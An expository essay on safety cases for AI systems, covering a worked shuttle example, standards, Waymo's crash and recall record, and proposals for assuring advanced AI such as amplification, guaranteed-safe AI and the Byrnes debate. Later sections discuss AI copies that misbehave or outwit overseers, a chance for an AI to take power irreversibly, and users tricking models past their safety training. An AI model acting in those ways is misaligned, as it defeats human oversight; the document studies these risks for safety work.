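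Validators check whether the content makes sense, for example whether a value lies in the expected range or an answer addresses the question. They caught 81% of the errors that had passed the format check. If validators did as well on a 100-step task where each step is 99% accurate, and the system corrected every mistake they caught, the task would succeed 83% of the time instead of 37%. The errors a validator can catch depend on the information it has. A simple validator can reject a $500 refund on a $50 order, but it also needs the refund policy and the correct facts about the order to reject a $50 refund for a customer who isn't entitled to one.

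## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

Engineers can test the shuttle's network, prove properties of its guard and measure its brakes, but the town that wants to run it needs to know whether the whole shuttle is safe enough. A safety case is the argument that uses those separate results to support a conclusion about the whole shuttle. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy in which narrower claims support a top claim about the whole system, and evidence such as a test result or a proof supports the narrowest claims.

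Engineers first list the hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptable risk of harm. They change the design to remove or reduce these hazards and write down what the system must do to stay safe. They then check that the specifications are enough to meet these requirements, that the program meets the specifications, and that anything nobody required, such as the unused part of a software library, does no harm. A conventional program can pass all these checks, but a learned pedestrian detector has no full specification to check it against, and engineers cannot search its weights for parts that nobody required, so the safety case needs other evidence for it.

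### A safety case for the shuttle

The shuttle cannot have a sound safety case on its ordinary route, because it is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 100 million and its brakes alone fail ten times as often. If the town instead ran the shuttle only in daylight and fenced the route, the target would ease to 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ failures per demand, assuming one pedestrian a day.

The top claim is that the shuttle meets this target on this route. Four narrower claims support it:

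| Claim | Evidence | Assumed figure |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stays within its operating conditions | Timetable, speed limiter, fence inspections and a count of people who get in | 1 demand a day |
| The perception network misses few pedestrians | A random test of at least 3,000 demands without a failure | 1 miss in 1,000 |
| A lidar guard stops the shuttle for pedestrians the network misses | A proof of the guard's program, tests on the real shuttle, and a comparison of lidar and camera misses | 1% chance of a fault in the guard; lidar misses 5% of the people the network misses |
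| The brakes work | Tests on a bench and in the vehicle | 1 failure in 10 million |

The planner's failures add almost nothing, because the guard can brake without it. The failure probability per demand is therefore at most about

10⁻³ × (10⁻² + 0.05) + 10⁻⁷ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 25 times too high.

The lidar is the weakest component. If engineers could reduce both the 5% figure for the lidar and the 1% doubt about the guard to 0.1%, the total would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, just within the target. But to support 0.1% for the lidar, they would need about 3,000 pedestrians whom the network missed and the lidar detected. Collecting that many on the old open route would take 34 years. Engineers could stage the encounters, but they would then have to show that the staged misses resemble real ones.

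Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to withstand deliberate attempts to refute it, and this one has another gap. The figure for the network comes from people crossing an open road. The people inside a fence may be children who climbed over it or workers kneeling to repair it, and the network may do worse on them. So the fence makes the target easier to meet but also weakens the evidence about perception. A reviewer who checked each row of the table separately could miss this.

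### How much credit to give a learned component

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two strategies for systems with learned components, which differ in how much the safety case relies on those components. Under the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned components as little as possible and surround them with guards. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance in the learned components themselves through careful training, testing and analysis.

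The main argument for relying on guards is that very high reliability requires understanding how a component works, and nobody has that understanding of a large network. Engineers who built critical systems from off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin faced a similar problem and used similar methods. Bloomfield and Rushby also complain that work on trustworthiness often fails to realistically assess how much harm a failure could do, and therefore how much confidence is necessary. They mention projects that warn of existential risk but rely on testing and "red teams" (people who try to make a system misbehave).

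The main argument for the other strategy is that guards without learned perception brake hard and late, and cannot detect every hazard. Several groups have therefore proposed adapting the traditional process, so that engineers identify the hazards, write requirements, and then collect training data that covers them. Deciding when the data are sufficient is difficult. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers need so much data that they often have another AI system label it, which makes the quality of the data doubtful.

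The shuttle's safety case needs to give some credit to both the network and the guard. If it gave the network no credit, the guard would have to meet the target alone, and the 1% doubt about the guard's design is already about 4,000 times too large for that. If it gave the network full credit and left out the guard, the network would have to handle 1.25 million random demands without a failure, and engineers would need new evidence each time they retrained it.

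Most practical designs fall in between, and Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight. They consider a system without a guard unassured, however well its developers trained it. Adding a guard that relies on the same perception does not change this. A guard with its own learned perception does not help either, because neither picture of the surroundings is assured. They find that two different perception systems contributing to a single picture can justify weak assurance, which they associate with failure rates around 10⁻³. For strong assurance, around 10⁻⁹, they require a conventional backup guard that does not use learned perception.

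This ranking is sound for hazards the backup can detect. It is less useful for a car in city traffic, where the backup may not recognize the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both strategies.

### What standards ask of learned components

In the United States, no federal agency approves a driverless car's software before the car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates problems afterward. Some states, including California, also require permits.

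Aviation regulators approve systems in advance, but their rules for learned components are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 that sets out "learning assurance", a process for showing that errors in the data and training have been found and corrected. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. EASA followed it with a formal proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025. As of November 2026, SAE International and EUROCAE, which write industry standards, were still developing a joint process standard for AI in aircraft, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*.

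ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, is a technical report that covers all kinds of machinery and sets no binding requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, those that also need extra measures, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A committee has been drafting a more formal successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. The National Academies cite it as a good example because it requires evidence and reasoning for every claim.

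| Document | Credit for architecture | Credit for the training process |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance and proposal | Monitoring during operation and human oversight | Learning assurance, including checks on data and on how well the model generalizes |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Safety requirements that the system passes down to the learned component | A development process with independent verification |
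| ISO/PAS 8800 | Redundancy and monitoring around the AI component | Requirements for data, training and testing |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Supervision by conventional components, especially where the AI is poorly understood | More credit where engineers can explain and verify the technology |
| UL 4600 | Any design that the safety case can justify | Any process that the safety case can justify |
| National Academies report | Designs that allow for perception errors | Data that cover the operating conditions, though such data are always incomplete |

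Grosvenor and colleagues argue that the aviation, space and nuclear documents have converged on one pattern, in which an independent monitor checks the learned component, hard limits constrain it and a person can override it. They add that these documents range from a research literature to a proposed rule and are not a single certification system. Their company sells a system built on the same pattern, so they have an interest in this reading. But one recent case fits it. The US Federal Aviation Administration began using AI to help manage airspace in September 2026, and human controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

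The National Academies' report leans toward using system architecture to handle perception errors. It concludes that learned perception "will never be perfect" and that designers have to allow for its mistakes, for example by having a vehicle slow down when it cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead.

None of these documents explains how to derive a failure probability from the quality of the training process. A developer could meet every data requirement and still not know whether the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The developer has to measure the performance of the network or the whole vehicle to find out.

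### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest public record of a complete driverless system. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |
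| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | about 93 | 7 |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage.

An outside study reached a similar result with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) analyzed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They concluded that this was true of only 22% of the 736 crashes.

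Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

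The study provides much less evidence about pedestrians, who matter most for the shuttle. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, so the true pedestrian crash rate could be anywhere from 97% lower than for human drivers to 69% higher. Waymo's longer record is better evidence on this point.

Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so some of the drop in injuries comes from having fewer people to hurt, not from better driving. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a system safe.

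Deaths are still too rare to show much about whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. American roads had about 12.6 deaths per billion miles in 2023. At that rate, human drivers would have about 2.5 deaths in 200 million miles and 3.4 in Waymo's 271 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 8% chance of covering 200 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

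The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it does not match Waymo's driving well. The figures from Teoh and colleagues imply that human-driven vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas were in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about six over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had only about three crashes with a serious injury or worse, so at most about three were fatal. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The deaths alone therefore do not yet prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, though they probably do, given how few serious injuries they cause.

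If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, their record amounts to one serious crash about every 6 million hours, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. Waymo's perception is largely learned, yet this rate is close to the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷, which seems out of reach when engineers multiply the shuttle's component figures. The two numbers measure different things, since the target also counts failures that hurt nobody and Waymo's figure also counts crashes that others caused. Still, Waymo's record is the best available evidence that a composite system can be much safer than one would expect from the measured errors of its parts.

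No comparable figure exists for Tesla's robotaxis. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate. Tesla does publish crash rates for customers who use its supervised driving software, but these measure the software and the driver together, because the driver is supposed to take over when the software makes a mistake.

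### Failures that crash rates leave out

A system can have an excellent crash record while a specific claim about it is false. In 2025, Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses. Cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights would drive on before the lights went out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November and announced a recall in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said it believed the fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

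The violations continued. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has not reached a conclusion, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

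A similar sequence of events occurred with closed freeway lanes. Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). More incidents followed, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued another recall, which covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

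Another recall on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, then crashed after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A test with an officer in plain view would not have revealed this weakness.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not show most of these problems. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate, and the human figures cover only ordinary streets, not freeways. A safety case for the whole service therefore needs separate claims about school buses, closed lanes and police signals, each with its own evidence.

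A low fleet-wide crash rate also doesn't show whether a car drove carefully enough before a particular crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026), and the NTSB is conducting another. Investigators can ask whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there.

### Why fleet records do not identify the best architecture

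Waymo describes ten lessons about AI design, including the use of several types of sensor and a separate layer that checks proposed paths, and says its safety data validate these lessons. The data are good evidence that the complete service works, but they cannot show which part of the design is responsible, because Waymo has used its sensors, detailed maps, validation layer and choice of routes together. Waymo has also changed its software many times over the 271 million miles the data cover, so the results are an average over many versions.

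A comparison with Tesla would have the same problem, even if Tesla published its mileage. Besides their different sensors and maps, the fleets would differ in cities, weather, speed limits and help from remote staff.

To isolate the effect of one part, engineers would have to change only that part and send otherwise identical cars to the same streets. Suppose Waymo removed the validation layer from half its cars, and their rate of injury crashes rose by 20%, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level, Waymo would need about 640 million miles with each design. Detecting a doubling would take about 35 million miles with each. But no responsible company would remove a safety layer from cars on public roads, so engineers have to make such comparisons in simulation, where the results depend on the simulator.

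### Which evidence survives an update

The National Academies point out that a system on open roads will keep meeting new things, such as unfamiliar kinds of vehicle, and that developers therefore have to keep collecting data and retraining. For each new version, developers have to work out which evidence still applies.

In *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo says that before it releases a software update that affects safety, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle, it applies the same twelve criteria it used for its first driverless service. An internal safety board reviews whether the remaining risk is within targets set in advance. Waymo then uses data from the road to check whether its risk estimate was right. The process is sensible, but the school-bus recall suggests that a fix can pass internal review and still fail in service.

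Suppose the shuttle's engineers retrain its network and change nothing else:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Random test of the network | No longer valid; engineers repeat it with recordings they did not use for training |
| Proof and tests of the guard's program | Still valid, as long as the guard shares nothing with the network |
| Lidar's miss rate on people the network misses | No longer valid, because the new network misses different people |
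| Brake tests, fence and timetable | Still valid |
| Months of safe operation | Useful only with separate reasons to think the new version is no worse |

The lidar result is easy to overlook because the lidar itself has not changed. If retraining eliminates the network's easy misses and those that remain are people in thick fog, the lidar may miss far more than 5% of them. The shuttle would still be safer than before, as long as the network has no new misses, but by less than the network's own test suggests.

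Engineers can test a new version cheaply on old recordings, but each reuse makes the result a little less trustworthy. If they train ten versions and keep the one that does best on the recordings, part of its advantage is luck. They should also compare versions case by case. If a new network misses 40 pedestrians where the old one missed 60, but the old one detected 15 of those 40, engineers should find out who those 15 people are before releasing it.

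### Indicators that a claim has failed

Operators who monitor the lesser claims in a safety case can learn that a claim is false before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby call the measures used for this safety performance indicators, and UL 4600 has extensive requirements for them. For example, a safety case may claim that a car keeps at least a meter away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

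For the shuttle, a useful indicator is how often the guard stops for a person the network missed. A fleet of 100 shuttles on fenced routes would meet 10,000 pedestrians in 100 days. If the network misses one in 1,000, as claimed, it should miss about ten of them. Engineers could reject that claim if it missed 20 or more, because the chance of that many misses would be only about three in 1,000 if the claim were true. Over the same 100 days, they would expect only 0.6 failures to brake, too few to reveal a problem.

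The number of people who get inside the fence gives an even earlier warning. If it rises from one a day to two, the shuttle no longer meets the conditions in its safety case, even if the network has not missed anyone.

These indicators have limits. The count leaves out people whom both the network and the lidar miss, and someone has to review the recordings to separate the network's real misses from the guard's false alarms. Engineers also have to think of an indicator before they can monitor it. At Waymo, counting the cars that set off before a bus's lights went out would have tested the school-bus fix directly.

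An indicator is useful only if the operator acts on it. In aviation, regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Another response is to withdraw only the claim that failed, as when California barred Waymo from freeways but let its robotaxis continue on ordinary streets.

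## Whether the approach extends to general-purpose AI

The shuttle's safety case depends on a fixed task and a fixed route, and a general-purpose AI model has neither. People use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and its developers cannot list the situations in which it will be used. Several researchers have proposed making advanced AI safe by building it from parts that are easier to trust. Each proposal depends on some step that extends the safety of the parts to the whole system.

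### Bounded services instead of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating a text or designing an engine part. Earlier writers mostly imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's account, one of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost anything without any one system doing everything. The networks inside the services may stay opaque, but engineers would control them by restricting the information and resources that each service receives.

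Drexler expected developers to prefer this design because it also works better. A network trained only on driving has few examples of a child chasing a ball into the road, but a component that has learned about people in many settings, including playgrounds, would predict that a child might do this. Drexler saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system for conversation, driving and research.

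Identical agents can also pool their experience. If N agents do this, and developers promptly correct the cause of each new error, the chance that a particular agent meets a given error is at most about 1/N. This assumes the correction works, but it may not. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it.

The proposal assumes that developers keep the services bounded and that the combined services do not start to behave like an agent. Drexler leaves the conditions for avoiding such behavior to further study, and says that services reduce the problem of controlling agents but do not solve it. Developments since 2019 have also gone partly against the prediction. Language models trained on one huge body of text became good at conversation, programming and mathematics, and companies now let them work alone for hours. These products still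 contain separate parts, such as search tools and guards, but one general model does most of the reasoning.

### Many fallible copies

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building a capable system out of weak ones. Many copies of a weak but well-behaved AI would work together on a task too hard for any one of them. Developers would then train a new AI to do the group's work faster, and repeat the process with copies of the new AI.

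Splitting a task this way can make a rare bad behavior more likely to affect the result, just as occasional mistakes add up over an agent's long task. If each copy behaves badly 1% of the time and one bad decision ruins the result, a task of ten decisions fails 9.6% of the time, and splitting each decision again raises that rate.

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, in which three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then approves the proposals it finds acceptable, and the group picks one with the most approvals. If two of the three copies are bad, the group will probably choose badly, but this is rare. More often only one is bad, and the result then depends on how well the two good copies recognize a bad proposal. The table assumes that copies go bad independently and that two bad copies always win.

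| How often the group picks the one bad proposal | Failure rate of one decision | Failure rate of the ten-decision task |
|---|---|---|
| No voting, one copy decides | 1% | 9.6% |
| One time in three, as by chance | 1% | 9.7% |
| One time in ten | 0.32% | 3.2% |
| Never | 0.03% | 0.3% |

At an error rate of one in ten, a second round of voting with nine copies per decision brings the failure rate for the whole task back to about 1%. The group could then take on harder tasks without becoming less reliable, as long as the copies have enough time left to do the work after debating it.

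Voting among copies of a general-purpose AI is harder than ordinary majority voting. A decision, unlike a calculation, may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that favor different good answers cannot recognize each other's as good, the group cannot get its failure rate below 1%. A copy may also fail partway through a long plan, and the others cannot continue it unless all three agreed on it beforehand. Finally, a bad copy that is much cleverer than the good ones may outwit them. The million-step puzzle experiment avoided these difficulties because every move had one right answer and no copy needed its own plan.

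Christiano's scheme also assumes that copies misbehave at random. If a particular input makes most copies misbehave, voting makes failure on that input more likely. He proposed handling such inputs separately, by breaking each input into pieces so that no copy sees all of it, but later wrote that this procedure could not work by itself.

### Good parts in a bad organization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that Christiano's approach might fail even if every copy behaved well. He adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that the whole system may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot even influence what it orders in a restaurant. Similarly, a large group of copies might carry out a plan that no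 individual copy understands, so their good intentions would not affect it.

His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus. He imagined copies that each work for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He could not see how they would invent the method together except by blindly executing the steps of some larger intelligence, whose goals might differ from theirs.

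Christiano replied that he did not assume good parts always make a good whole. He thought an AI becomes dangerous through particular kinds of optimization, meaning a powerful search for whatever scores well on some measure. He wanted to start with copies that do no harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that a group could run a harmful search without intending to, and that this would defeat the scheme. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces. He hoped to settle this by experiment, but was unsure which tasks Yudkowsky would accept as hard enough.

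Yudkowsky's example refutes the claim that well-behaved parts always form a well-behaved system, much as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander does for ordinary engineering. It does not show that every arrangement of copies fails. Christiano still needs a condition that people can check, and nobody yet has a test for "no harmful optimization".

The computing required is a further obstacle. One version they discussed would have needed a million separate AI systems to check each other. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach. Running nine copies per decision already takes nine times the computing, although the copies can run at the same time.

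### Parts that people can understand

Yudkowsky's objection would be weaker if people could understand what the group was doing at every level. Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, explains why such understanding is usual for hand-engineered products and rare for learned ones. In a search, such as the training of a neural network, a computer tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores best. In design, engineers build a product from parts and give each part a simple and accurate description. A programmer who uses a database needs to know that a stored row will come back on request, but not where the computer keeps it. Engineers understand a car in this way, down to the parts of its engine, but nobody yet understands a product of evolution such as a tree that well.

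Flint's example is a program that sorts whole numbers in a setting where one wrong result would kill people. The conditions for training a network to do this are nearly ideal, because the specification is perfect and a computer can generate unlimited examples. But every test has a longest list, and passing the test does not guarantee that the network will sort longer lists correctly. A programmer who reads a conventional sorting program can see why it works for any length. Flint therefore wants researchers to automate design, so that computers can produce parts together with their descriptions at the scale of present-day training.

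This would work only if good solutions exist in a form that people can understand. Flint discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that they often do. Because data is limited, many different models do almost equally well, and some of these are probably simple. Rudin's group has found short lists of rules that predict whether a person will be arrested again. Images are harder. For these, Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known pictures. People can check the comparisons, but the networks' early layers remain opaque.

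Conjecture, an AI company in London, wants to build AI as what it calls cognitive software. Conjecture's *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance* proposes keeping new skills in short, readable programs instead of in a network's weights. The inspiration is Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 played Minecraft, a video game, by writing small programs that later programs could reuse. But after writing sensible programs such as "craftChest", Voyager produced narrow ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Each program was readable, but the collection was becoming a mess because nothing made the system reorganize its work into general parts.

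Conjecture also hopes to teach models selected facts while checking what they infer from each, and eventually to write programs that imitate human reasoning. It calls the teaching research highly speculative. It says the ideal starting point would be an "empty" language model, trained on patterns but not facts, which it cannot afford to build.

The readable programs still call an ordinary language model for anything difficult, which is the approach's weak point. One of Conjecture's examples is a single line that requests a random fluffy mammal. The line is easy to read, but it does not explain how the model picks the animal. Human skill is often just as hard to write down. Conjecture notes that mathematicians pass on many proof techniques by word of mouth, and would consider turning such intuitions into reusable software a major milestone. If most of an AI's ability lies in steps that nobody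 can write down, a readable structure around them gives only limited assurance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) treats the AI as opaque and proposes proving that its effects are acceptable. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of harm. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modeled world. Because the verifier checks the proof, nobody has to trust its source, as with proof checkers in mathematics.

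One kind of proof uses a danger score. Suppose an AI controls a power grid, and a formula gives every state of the grid a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in every dangerous state. Suppose also that, under the AI's control, the average score one step later is never higher than the present score. If the grid starts with a score of 0.01, the probability that it ever reaches a dangerous state is at most 1%. If the probability were higher, the dangerous states alone would push the average score above 0.01. Finding such a formula can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so an AI can search for one.

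The 1% applies to the real grid only if the world model is right. Engineers have good equations for power grids. An AI that runs a company would need a model of how customers, competitors and governments respond to it, and a formula that identifies every harmful state of the world, but nobody has either. Bloomfield and Rushby regard guaranteed safety as speculative, which is a fair judgment for general-purpose AI. The approach is more realistic for narrow controllers, since verifiers already prove similar properties of small networks that control simulated cars.

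The British research agency ARIA has been testing these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million program. It originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ARIA dropped its plan to fund a specialist machine-learning team because ordinary AI models would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. His successor, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

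Before publishing the revised plan, ARIA also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a proposal deadline at the end of October 2026. The program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

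ARIA has therefore moved from proving that an AI is safe to using AI to prove that other software is safe. This goal is much more achievable because people can specify what a firewall should block. An earlier American program, HACMS, showed that verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, could withstand expert attackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But verifying a firewall does not show that the AI that wrote it is safe. Ammann adds that people will still have to examine the specifications and assumptions carefully, and lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

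### The argument over reliable parts

A February 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong addressed the main question behind these proposals, starting from two older remarks by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI. In 2021 Achiam called it a serious mistake for people worried about extinction from AI to reject the safety practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he urged the field to write a real specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages of required behaviors and error tolerances.

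Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, addressed this question in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people. Byrnes had worked as a physicist at a firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers there knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They could calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and they ran tests mainly to find mistakes in the calculation. The sensor package worked on its first flight, although nobody could test it near the sun beforehand.

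Byrnes thinks a detailed specification of this kind is impossible for AGI. His example is an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that can do unforeseen work would be very valuable, so companies have a strong incentive to build it. The same objection applies to Drexler's AI services, which need tasks that someone has already defined.

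Byrnes thinks a list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either. A capable AI that follows only the letter of the rules will find loopholes. If it reliably follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would work as well as 300 pages of rules.

Even so, Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum. In his view, AIs will have to behave well the first time they have a real chance to take power irreversibly, without a rehearsal. He does not think gradual progress removes this difficulty, just as testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield would not show that the full-size bomb won't ignite the atmosphere.

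A commenter replied that Byrnes was judging engineering on too large a scale. Vehicle engineering is useful even though engineers cannot predict how millions of cars will change society. Similarly, researchers could aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as having a language model succeed at certain kinds of hacking in 99.99% of single runs. The commenter suspected that Byrnes saw no benefit in building a complex system from robust parts.

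Byrnes said that his objection concerned distribution shift, not the complexity of traffic. He compared the proposal to engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometers an hour. Even a single such car may fail at high speed in cold rain. He was willing to believe that language models could become 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but he did not consider them robust, because users could still trick all of them into ignoring their safety training. Engineers need a deep understanding of a system to predict what it will do in conditions they cannot test. The commenter answered that they probably both supported reliability work on small systems but disagreed about how much it would help with the larger problem.

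Other readers defended parts of the engineering approach. One suggested that if 99.9% of the copies of a superintelligent AI were well behaved, they could help contain the rest, much as other systems are designed to tolerate unreliable parts. This resembles Christiano's idea, and it fails if new conditions make most copies misbehave together. Another reader recommended Leveson's methods, which specify unwanted outcomes and the situations that allow them, rather than everything the system should do. But a third, who had worked on large cloud systems, warned that beyond about 99.9%, each further improvement costs far more than the last.

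Byrnes and the commenter both want reliable parts, but they disagree about whether a success rate measured on narrow tasks is useful evidence about untested conditions. Researchers could examine this with a component that has a well-supported success rate of 99.99%, which requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. They would change its conditions in ways its developers had not prepared for, after the developers had predicted the results. A few dozen trials would reveal a drop to 80%. If the rate stayed high through many such changes, or if the developers correctly predicted where it would fall, the commenter's position would be much stronger. The researchers should then put the component into a larger system and check whether the whole system also fails less often in the new conditions.

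The evidence so far supports Byrnes on robustness. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, some agents did noticeably worse when a request was merely reworded. The commenter is right that reliable parts are still valuable, as Waymo's crash record suggests for cars in familiar conditions. But no experiment can safely reproduce the situation that worries Byrnes most, in which AIs could actually take control, so relying on good results elsewhere would also require understanding why they should carry over.

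### From detailed rules to judgment

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a long document about how its models should behave. One reader of Byrnes's post remarked that much of the safety work on current models consists of writing such documents, which grow as the models become more capable. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved partly away from detailed rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover.

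OpenAI organized the new version of its Model Spec around five values: following people's intentions, limiting harm, honesty and openness, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

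The change to OpenAI's Model Spec may be smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

Neither version is a specification like a tax program's, because two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer showed enough care. OpenAI can measure how often people approve of a model's behavior, but only as an average over the cases they examined. Relying on judgment is reasonable for long tasks that no list of rules could cover, but it makes safety depend more on a learned ability that nobody can fully specify. Byrnes would say that getting a model to reliably follow the spirit of a rule is as unsolved as getting it to follow 300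 pages of rules. Some of the firm boundaries are easier to assure because fixed rules outside the model, like those in CaMeL, can enforce them regardless of the model's output.
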